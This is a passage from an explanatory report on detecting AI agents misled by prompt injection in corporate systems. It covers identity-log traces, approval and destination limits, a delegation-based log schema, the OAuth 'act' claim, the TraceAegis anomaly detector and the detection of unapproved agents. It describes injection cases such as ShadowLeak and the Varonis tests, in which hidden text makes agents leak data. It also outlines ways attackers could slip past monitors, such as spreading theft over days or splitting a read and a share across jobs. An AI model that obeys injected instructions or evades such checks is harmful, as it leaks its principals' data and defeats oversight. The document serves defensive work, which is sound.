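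Errors like these may be common when an agent can publish. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports on a test by Cyberhaven, a data security company, in which agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated publishing tasks. The result suggests that a firm shouldn't rely on the model to recognise what is confidential. Because Cyberhaven chose the tasks, the result isn't an estimate of how often agents leak data in ordinary work.

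### Traces that a misled agent might leave

These cases suggest that sign-in records can't reveal a misled agent, because the entries are the same whether the agent is following instructions from its owner or from an email.

Microsoft's February 2026 guidance on OpenClaw describes a related scenario in which a user installs a malicious skill, an add-on containing code for the agent to run, and an attacker uses it to obtain the agent's tokens. Microsoft warns that what the attacker does next "often resembles legitimate automation" unless the firm has strong monitoring and logging. An agent misled by an email should be even harder to notice, because it keeps using its own address, while a thief with copied tokens may connect from a new one.

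But identity monitoring also covers changes to an account, and a firm can combine it with records of what the account did. Some kinds of agent misuse show up in those changes or records.

| Trace | When it could appear | When it would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| New recipient | The agent emails data to an outsider | The data leaves in a web request, or goes to a familiar address or channel |
| Unusual volume of reading | The agent searches or copies a whole mailbox | The attacker wants one message, or the owner's own request was already broad |
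| First mailbox rule | The agent hides warnings or forwards future mail | The agent lacks permission to make rules, or moves messages one at a time |
| New consent | The agent approves an application for the attacker | The agent's existing access is enough, or the firm's policy blocks the approval |
| Unfamiliar resource | The agent opens a service or site outside its usual work | The data is in the mailbox it reads every day, or the log names only the wider service |

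ShadowLeak would probably have left none of these traces, because the agent already had access to the inbox, the victim had asked it to read the day's email, and the data left through a web page. Varonis's first two tests would have shown a new recipient. The consent test could have produced a new consent if the agent had been less careful.

**New recipients.** This is the most direct of the five signals, but it would produce many false alarms. Suppose 200 people at Ines's firm have assistants that can send mail, and each assistant writes to two new outside addresses a week. That makes 20,800 legitimate first contacts a year. If attackers trick assistants into sending data to unknown addresses 12 times in that year, the precision of an alert on every new recipient is

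12 / (12 + 20,800) ≈ 0.06%

Tomas would get about 80 alerts each working day, nearly all about ordinary business. The detector also has to define "new" carefully. If it treats anyone who has emailed the mailbox as a known contact, Dan's email makes the attacker's address a known contact before the agent replies. If it counts only addresses the mailbox has sent email to, an attacker can start with a harmless question and ask for the credentials after the agent replies.

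An alert on the number of messages an agent reads is better at limiting a large theft than at detecting a small one. Suppose Deskhand opens an average of 100 messages a morning, with a standard deviation of 10, and the alert triggers above 130. An instruction to copy all 20,000 messages in Ines's mailbox would trigger it on the first day. Reading one extra message that contains a price list or password would not.

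An attacker could take more by spreading the theft over many days. If hidden instructions made Deskhand open five extra messages every morning, it would average 105 and collect 150 extra messages in 30 days. Assuming normally distributed counts and independent days, the chance of at least one alert in that month would be only about 17%. The instructions would have to keep working from one day to the next, which Microsoft warns can happen with OpenClaw if an attacker changes the agent's saved memory or task files.

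An agent's first mailbox rule deserves attention even if its name and conditions don't trigger the detectors for malicious rules. Most assistants that summarise mail never need to create a rule, though those that organise the inbox may. In ShadowLeak, the attacker had no reason to create one because the victim wouldn't receive any reply or warning that needed hiding.

Microsoft lists new OAuth consents among the ways an attacker can keep control of an OpenClaw agent, along with scheduled jobs, altered tasks and permanently approved tools. Only the new consents are likely to appear in a directory's audit log. The others are on the machine that runs the agent, so an identity team that finds no new consent can't conclude that the agent hasn't been compromised. Microsoft's search for recently changed applications with high privileges also depends on App Governance, an optional part of Defender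 for Cloud Apps.

If an email misled Deskhand into looking through payroll files, its access to an unfamiliar resource would be a useful clue. In ShadowLeak and Varonis's credentials test, though, the data was already in the mailbox.

A service may sometimes be able to detect more than the sign-in fields show. Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026), quoting Axios, reports that major American banks are detecting unauthorised outside agents in customers' accounts, and that some of these agents attempted actions that appeared to be independent of the customers' instructions. To be sure of that, a bank would need to know what the customer had asked for, but that request is normally stored by the agent's vendor or on the customer's computer.

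### Approvals, destination limits and other defences

Because the traces are unreliable, much of security companies' advice is about what an agent may do without a person's approval. Varonis recommends that firms either stop an agent from writing to addresses it hasn't corresponded with or require a person to approve the first message. It also recommends requiring approval for forwarding credentials and financial requests.

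Asking employees to approve messages to new recipients works better than sending an alert for each one. Tomas would be overwhelmed by 400 alerts a week, but each employee would get only two prompts a week and usually knows whether the message is expected. The prompt has to show the full address and the attached data, since an employee who saw only "Reply to Dan" would probably approve it. People also become careless when a program asks too often, which is a reason to reserve prompts for new recipients and sensitive actions.

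Digital Matters' *What Is Grok Bot?* (2026) says that Grok Bot stops for approval before sending, publishing, paying or deleting. In Mac's case, this step either didn't run before the post or didn't prevent it. A rule requiring approval only for new outside recipients wouldn't have applied, because the message went to colleagues.

Limiting which sites the agent could open would have been more effective against ShadowLeak. Radware notes that OpenAI already restricted where ChatGPT could load images from, but observed no comparable restriction on the pages Deep Research could open. A list of permitted sites would have stopped the request to the attacker's server, but it would also make a research agent much less useful. The list could also fail if a permitted site let anyone publish pages or collect data there.

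Who can set such a limit depends on where the agent runs. Microsoft advises firms to let machines that run OpenClaw connect only to destinations the business needs. A firm can enforce this on its own network, where it can also record the agent's traffic. Deskhand and ChatGPT run on their vendors' servers, so the firm can't do either for them and has to rely on whatever controls the vendor offers.

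Varonis also suggests giving an agent less access when an email from outside the company triggers its work. This would stop a stranger's message from sending the agent into the firm's document sites or customer database. In the credentials test, the agent found the credentials in the mailbox itself, so this limit would have done little, and keeping passwords out of email would have helped more.

There is little published evidence for these defences. Varonis says that its safety instructions "measurably reduced compromise rates" but gives no rates. Of the four outcomes it describes, the instructions changed only one, the gift card, and didn't prevent either of the two leaks. Varonis gives no before-and-after results for approvals, recipient limits or reduced access. Microsoft's guidance and Radware's recommendations don't include measurements either.

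Radware considers removing hidden text from emails worthwhile but insufficient. It prefers checking continuously whether an agent's actions fit what its user asked for, and blocking those that don't. Such a check could in principle catch Deskhand opening a strange web address during a summary, but it needs a record of each tool the agent used, which sign-in logs don't contain. The check may also miss the customer export, since answering colleagues' requests was part of Pinchy's job. Radware offers a product for protecting agents, so it has a commercial interest in this approach.

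Most of Microsoft's advice on OpenClaw is meant to limit the damage even if nobody notices an attack. It recommends running the agent on a separate machine, with its own low-privilege accounts and no sensitive data, and regularly rebuilding that machine. If an email misleads the agent, it then has less to give away. This setup suits a trial better than an assistant like Deskhand, which needs Ines's real mail to be useful.

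After an incident, revoking Deskhand's tokens wouldn't remove the email that misled it. Tomas would have to delete that email from every mailbox that received it and check whether the agent had saved any of the email's instructions. Then he would need to replace any passwords in the messages the agent had read, because the attacker could use them without the agent.

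## Logs that tie each action to an agent and a delegated task

After an email misleads an agent, Tomas needs to know what the agent read and where it sent data during that job. Ordinary logs make this difficult because each service records the user, action and time in its own format, and usually doesn't record which job the action belonged to. An analyst has to group entries by user and time and assume the agent was doing only one job.

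*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proposes a log format that records the agent's job directly. Mishra and Sharad work at Splunk, a log analysis software company owned by Cisco. They call the job a delegation, meaning a lasting permission that a person or service gives an agent. It remains the same delegation however many sessions or programs the agent uses to carry it out.

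### Why the user and the time aren't enough

Suppose Ines gives Specbot, her firm's agent for parts specifications, two jobs at nine o'clock. One is to check the confidential price list against the stock records. The other is to write a delivery note and share it with a supplier. Specbot works on both at once, and the logs show four actions:

- 09:01: reads the price list
- 09:02: creates the delivery note
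- 09:03: shares the note with the supplier
- 09:04: reads the stock records

Every entry names Ines and Specbot. If each job includes at least one action, there are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 ways to divide the four actions between the two jobs, and the log looks the same for all of them. With 20 actions there are more than a million. Mishra and Sharad prove that if no recorded field depends on the job, different divisions produce identical logs, so no one can tell from the logs alone which one is right. An analyst can still make a sensible guess, for example that the stock records go with the price list.

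Existing identifiers are only partly useful for linking actions to tasks. A session identifier can cover a day of unrelated jobs, and one job can span several sessions if the agent retries a step or passes part of the work to another agent. Software engineers use traces to link a request to the requests it triggers, but an agent that reads three files in parallel may leave three separate traces.

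### The log schema

The proposal depends on a gateway, a program that handles every call between an agent and its tools. The gateway gives each job an identifier, links the job to an authenticated user and logs one event per call. It also translates each service's terms into a few common verbs, so "createLink" in one service and "addMember" in another both become "share". It doesn't need to read prompts or file contents. If it can't match a call to a job, it records the job as unknown instead of leaving the field out.

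The example column shows how Specbot might appear in the log if it shared a copy of the price list outside the firm.

| Field | Required | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| time | Yes | When the gateway captured the action | 16:00:10 |
| event_id | Yes | A unique number for the event | e57 |
| delegation_id | Yes | The job | del_42 |
| delegation_parent_id | No | The job that this one came from, if an agent passed work on | None |
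| principal.user_id | Yes | The person who gave the job | Ines |
| agent.agent_id | Yes | The agent | Specbot |
| agent.instance_id | No | The running copy of the agent | specbot-3 |
| tool.name | Yes | The service | SharePoint |
| tool.operation | No | The service's own name for the action | createLink |
| action.semantic | Yes | The common verb | share |
| action.outcome | No | Success, failure or unknown | success |
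| action.tier2.direction | No | Whether the action crossed the firm's boundary | external |
| action.tier2.principal_scope | No | The kind of recipient | external |
| resource.type | No | The kind of item | document |
| resource.id, resource.uri | No | The item and its location | prices-copy |
| resource.sensitivity_label | No | How sensitive the item is | confidential |
| target.principal_id | No | The recipient | An outside email address |
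| trace.trace_id, trace.span_id, trace.parent_span_id | No | Which step triggered which | T4, S9, none |
| workflow.workflow_id | No | A larger piece of work that may include several jobs | quarterly-review |
| labels | No | The firm's own tags | purchasing |

### Detecting a sensitive file shared outside the firm

One of the paper's threat examples is an agent that reads a sensitive file and then shares something with an outsider. Without the schema, a firm has to search each service's log for sensitive reads and external shares, look up the sensitivity labels, match user names across services and remove repeated attempts. It then treats events that occur within a set time of each other as one job.

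With a two-minute window, Specbot's morning activity would trigger a false alert, because it read the price list at 09:01 and shared the delivery note at 09:03. Suppose hidden text in a supplier's document then makes Specbot read the price list at 14:00 and share a copy at 16:00. The two-minute window would miss this, while a two-hour window would catch it but also link the price list to everything else Specbot shared that afternoon.

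With the schema, the firm can write the rule in terms of the job:

same delegation_id, AND a read with a high sensitivity_label, AND a share with principal_scope = external

The rule raises an alert for the afternoon's read and share, which have the same identifier, but not for the morning's two jobs, which have different ones. It also uses the parent field to cover any jobs that Specbot passed on to other agents.

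The rule uses optional fields, so a firm that recorded only the seven required ones couldn't run it. It also works only if someone has labelled the price list as sensitive. And it can produce false positives, since an agent may legitimately read confidential prices and then send a supplier a harmless answer during the same job.

The rule would still miss some leaks. The schema's guidance classes operations such as "get" and "download" as reads. If an agent leaked data by opening a web address, as in ShadowLeak, the log might therefore show a read and no share. Information can also pass from one job to another on a shared computer, as apparently happened with Grok Bot. The read and the share would then have different identifiers, so the rule would miss the leak.

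An intruder could deliberately exploit the same gap by telling the agent to read the files in one job and share them in another. Mishra and Sharad suggest searching for all of a user's external shares within a set period, regardless of job. That would work, but it brings back the time window that the identifier was meant to replace. They also suggest looking for an unusual number of short jobs from one person.

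The firm also has to decide where a job begins and ends. If it treats Deskhand's daily summary as one standing job, the rule could connect a file read in January with a message sent in March. Giving each morning's run a new identifier would avoid this.

### How well the schema regrouped actions

Mishra and Sharad tested the schema mainly on simulated data with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each: parallel reads across several services, a job divided between several agents, and a job with many retries. They then tried to regroup the actions without the job identifier, using the trace, the time window, or both together with the user, agent and tool. For each method, they measured the share of a job's actions it found and how many different groupings fitted the log. The table gives the medians.

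| Method | Parallel reads | Several agents | Many retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 6% found, 1 grouping | 100% found, 1 grouping | 4% found, 1 grouping |
| Time window | 100% found, 169 groupings | 100% found, 10,856 groupings | 100% found, 130 groupings |
| Combined | 100% found, 1,543 groupings | 100% found, 107,718 groupings | 100% found, 1,107 groupings |

In two of the three workflows, grouping by trace gave a single grouping that left out nearly all of the job's actions. It did well with several agents only because the simulation gave each of those jobs one connected trace. The other two methods found the actions but left many possible groupings. Their 100% score is less impressive than it looks, because putting every action in the log into one group would also score 100%. The paper's text gives 10,856 as the trace method's figure, but its results table lists that number under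 the time window, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain.

The schema makes every action findable and leaves only one way to group them, but only for actions that pass through the gateway. This follows from the design, so the experiment didn't need to show it. The simulation sent about 80% of calls through the gateway. If a leak consists of one read and one share, and each has an independent 80% chance of being logged, there is a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) that both are logged.

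A smaller test with real tool calls produced about 70,000 events. The extra fields increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Searches for leaks like the price list took two or three steps to write, compared with eight to 14 without the schema. The researchers expect more overhead in a large deployment. They didn't measure how many staged leaks an alert would catch or how many false positives it would raise.

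### The "act" claim

The schema needs a reliable source for the agent's name. An access token can supply it. Tokens often contain named fields called claims, and the "act" claim, short for actor, names whoever is using someone else's authority. South recommends it because services today often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. A token for Deskhand might include these claims:

```json
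{
  "sub": "ines",
  "client_id": "deskhand",
  "scope": "Mail.Read",
  "act": { "sub": "deskhand-summary-agent" }
}
```

The outer "sub" (subject) identifies Ines, who gave the permission. The "client_id" identifies the application's registration, and the "sub" inside "act" identifies the agent making the request. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) explains why the registration alone isn't enough to identify the agent. If Deskhand's vendor runs a summary agent and a scheduling agent under one registration, both have the same "client_id", and only "act" distinguishes them.

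If the summary agent passes work to a translation agent, the new token can name the translation agent in "act" and the summary agent in a second "act" nested inside the first. An investigator could then trace the delegation back to Ines.

The claim identifies the agent but not the job, so Tomas would still need something like delegation_id to separate Specbot's two morning tasks. It also doesn't prove that the agent made the request. A thief who copied Deskhand's token and could use it elsewhere would appear in the log as Deskhand's summary agent. The claim helps an investigator only if the service that receives the token logs the claim.

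### The state of the standards

The "act" claim already exists in OAuth Token Exchange, a published standard for trading one token for another. In October 2025, South named the claim as a way to close the gap in audit logs, and described passing authority between agents as a largely unsolved problem. Engineers have also written several draft proposals for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. These drafts expire after at most six months unless renewed.

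IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (2025), an August draft, describes how to get the user's explicit consent when an agent needs access and record the path from user to agent in the token. McGuinness's draft of April 2026 would give the "act" claim the same form in different types of token, add a label for the kind of actor, such as a person, a service or an AI agent, and let services indicate that they support the claim. No IETF working group had adopted this individual proposal, which was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

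Chains of agents need further rules. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the existing standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain when one token is exchanged for another. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each step, showing which token issuer added each agent. The IETF's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (July 2026) tries to combine several of these extensions, including evidence of the user's consent.

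A firm that wants the claim now therefore has to rely on what its own identity provider and services support, and the chain may break when it crosses into another company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure that other safety controls depend on.

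### TraceAegis and abnormal sequences of tool calls

A log that groups actions by job can also be used to check whether the job went as usual. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that learns from an agent's normal runs which tools the agent calls, in what order and under what conditions. The detector doesn't use the agent's identity, so it could in principle catch an agent that has signed in correctly but is following an outsider's instructions.

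One of the test agents in TraceAegis helps patients find the right hospital department. It normally looks up the symptoms, analyses the description and then contacts one or more departments. TraceAegis uses past runs to arrange the agent's tools in levels. Orthopaedics and psychiatry are on the same level, so the agent can contact either first for a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort. TraceAegis also splits each run into short units, which a language model then summarises as rules, such as "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

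TraceAegis checks the order of the agent's actions in a new run, then whether those actions meet the expected conditions. An agent that contacts a department before looking up the symptoms fails the first check. An agent that follows the usual order but sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the first check but fails the second.

Liu and colleagues created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for this agent and the same numbers for a purchasing agent. Half of the abnormal runs used unfamiliar sequences, and the other half used familiar sequences with something wrong in the content. With the DeepSeek-V3 model, TraceAegis found 96% of the abnormal hospital runs, and 97% of its alerts were correct. The same model without TraceAegis found 78% of them. Results depended on the model. With Google's smaller Gemma 3, TraceAegis found 71% of the abnormal purchasing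 runs, and 77% of its alerts were correct.

These precision figures come from a test in which misuse was common. The published results for DeepSeek-V3 fit a test set of about 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, with around ten false alarms, or 3.3% of the normal runs. If only one run in a thousand were abnormal, precision would be

0.963 / (0.963 + 999 × 0.033) ≈ 2.8%

The researchers also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, while the company's testers attacked the agent. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one attack, hidden text in a public code repository made the agent write its report before it had checked its findings. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this test.

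All three agents followed fairly fixed procedures. Deskhand's morning summary does too, so an unexpected web request in the middle of it would stand out. An assistant that takes any request Ines types would produce far fewer stable sequences for a detector to learn, and the detector could flag a new assignment as an attack, as Microsoft's detections could.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

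A gateway can't record an agent that someone runs on a laptop without telling the IT department. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested ways to find such agents on Windows computers. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent, because it can have a "behavioural twin". For example, an agent might keep a connection open to a language model and run commands on the computer. Its twin is the same program connected to an ordinary software library instead. A detector that uses only the connection and the commands has to flag both or neither.

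A connection to Anthropic's or OpenAI's service shows that a program uses a language model, but not that it is an agent, since a simple chat program makes the same connection and may never change a file. Canale and Soulis's open-source tool, Agent Detector, therefore looks for programs that both contact a known model service and run commands. It also checks settings, installed software and traces of past use.

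They tested it on one laptop with 12 small agents written for the experiment and nine harmless programs, three of which behaved like the agents. They repeated the test five times and counted what each detector flagged in most runs.

| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of scripting programs | 9 | 4 |
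| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural detectors flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. The researchers advise caution about Agent Detector's perfect score. They had corrected the tool after earlier runs of the same test, and they scanned each agent seconds after it started. Two of the 12 agents turned up in only three of the five runs. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of agents found is 74% to 100%.

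Timing matters more in real use, where the tool scans once an hour. In a separate test, an agent that worked in short bursts appeared in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. At that rate, if the agent worked for an hour and the tool scanned once, the tool would miss it about 62% of the time. If the agent worked through eight hourly scans, and the scans were independent, all eight would miss it only about 2% of the time.

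Many model services share their IP addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool has to recognise them by finding the service's name in the computer's DNS cache. The name stays there for only one to five minutes, so an agent that kept one connection open for an hour would usually go undetected. The tool also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine, and one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary.

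### What organisations would need

| Approach | What a firm needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and Sharad's schema | A gateway for every tool an agent uses, and labels on sensitive files | Calls that bypass the gateway leave no event |
| The "act" claim | An identity provider that issues it and services that check and log it | The rules for chains are still drafts |
| TraceAegis | Records of each tool's inputs and outputs, and many normal runs | New agents and changing jobs have little useful history |
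| Agent Detector | Software with high privileges on every managed computer, and a current list of AI services | Products and addresses change every month |

Many firms have not taken even the first step. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 IBM study of organisations that had suffered a data breach, which found that only 37% had policies for managing AI or detecting unapproved use. A firm could begin by putting a gateway in front of its most sensitive services, such as payroll. This would be useful even if agents could still reach less sensitive services, such as the staff calendar, without going through the gateway.

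### The privacy cost

Fuller logs also reveal more about employees. Mishra and Sharad's schema leaves out the contents of files and prompts, but file names often disclose private information. An event showing that Ines asked an agent to read a document called "sick-leave-options" at 11 at night reveals something about her health. TraceAegis has to compare what went into each tool with what came out, so it needs more data. If the firm stores those records, its security logs could contain parts of emails and price lists, and an intruder might find the logs easier to steal than the mailboxes.

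Agent Detector collects much less. It records which AI tool it found and for which user, but not what the user asked. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that these hourly findings still add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent. They advise firms to decide how long to keep the records and who may search them, and to assume that European data protection law requires an impact assessment. In France, an employer with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before introducing such monitoring.

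Their tool shows each user of an unapproved agent a notice to acknowledge. This makes the monitoring less secretive and may solve the problem without an investigation, since many employees don't know a policy exists.

Naming the agent in every token creates a similar risk across companies. South warns that the traceability that auditors want could let others follow a person's agents from service to service and build a profile of that person. One remedy is for an agent to prove only what a service needs to know, such as its permission to read medical records, without revealing which agent it is. Some of Prasad and colleagues' proposed formats likewise disclose only part of the chain. An investigator would then have less evidence, unless the token issuer kept the full chain and could release it after an incident.

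### When an agent uses a person's session

If Ines runs an agent in her own browser, its requests go straight to Microsoft with the token from her login. They don't pass through the gateway, so they have no delegation_id, and TraceAegis has no tool calls to examine. The token has no "act" claim either, because Entra issued it to Ines and has no record of the agent.

Agent Detector might find an AI browser or extension installed on her laptop. But it is designed to ignore browsers' connections to AI services, since employees use chat websites all the time and firms can monitor those through their web filters. If the agent runs in a browser on its vendor's servers, the laptop may contain no evidence of it.

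South describes Web Bot Auth, a proposal that could help with some of these agents. The company that runs the agent adds a cryptographic signature to each web request, so the website can recognise the agent even when it works in a person's account. This works only if the company cooperates, and an intruder using an agent in a stolen session would have a strong reason to leave the signature out.

Without a signature, Tomas could only compare the records he has. Suppose Agent Detector found an AI browser running on Ines's laptop at 10:00, and the mailbox log showed 300 messages opened in the next minute. He would have good reason to call her, but all 300 entries would list only her name.
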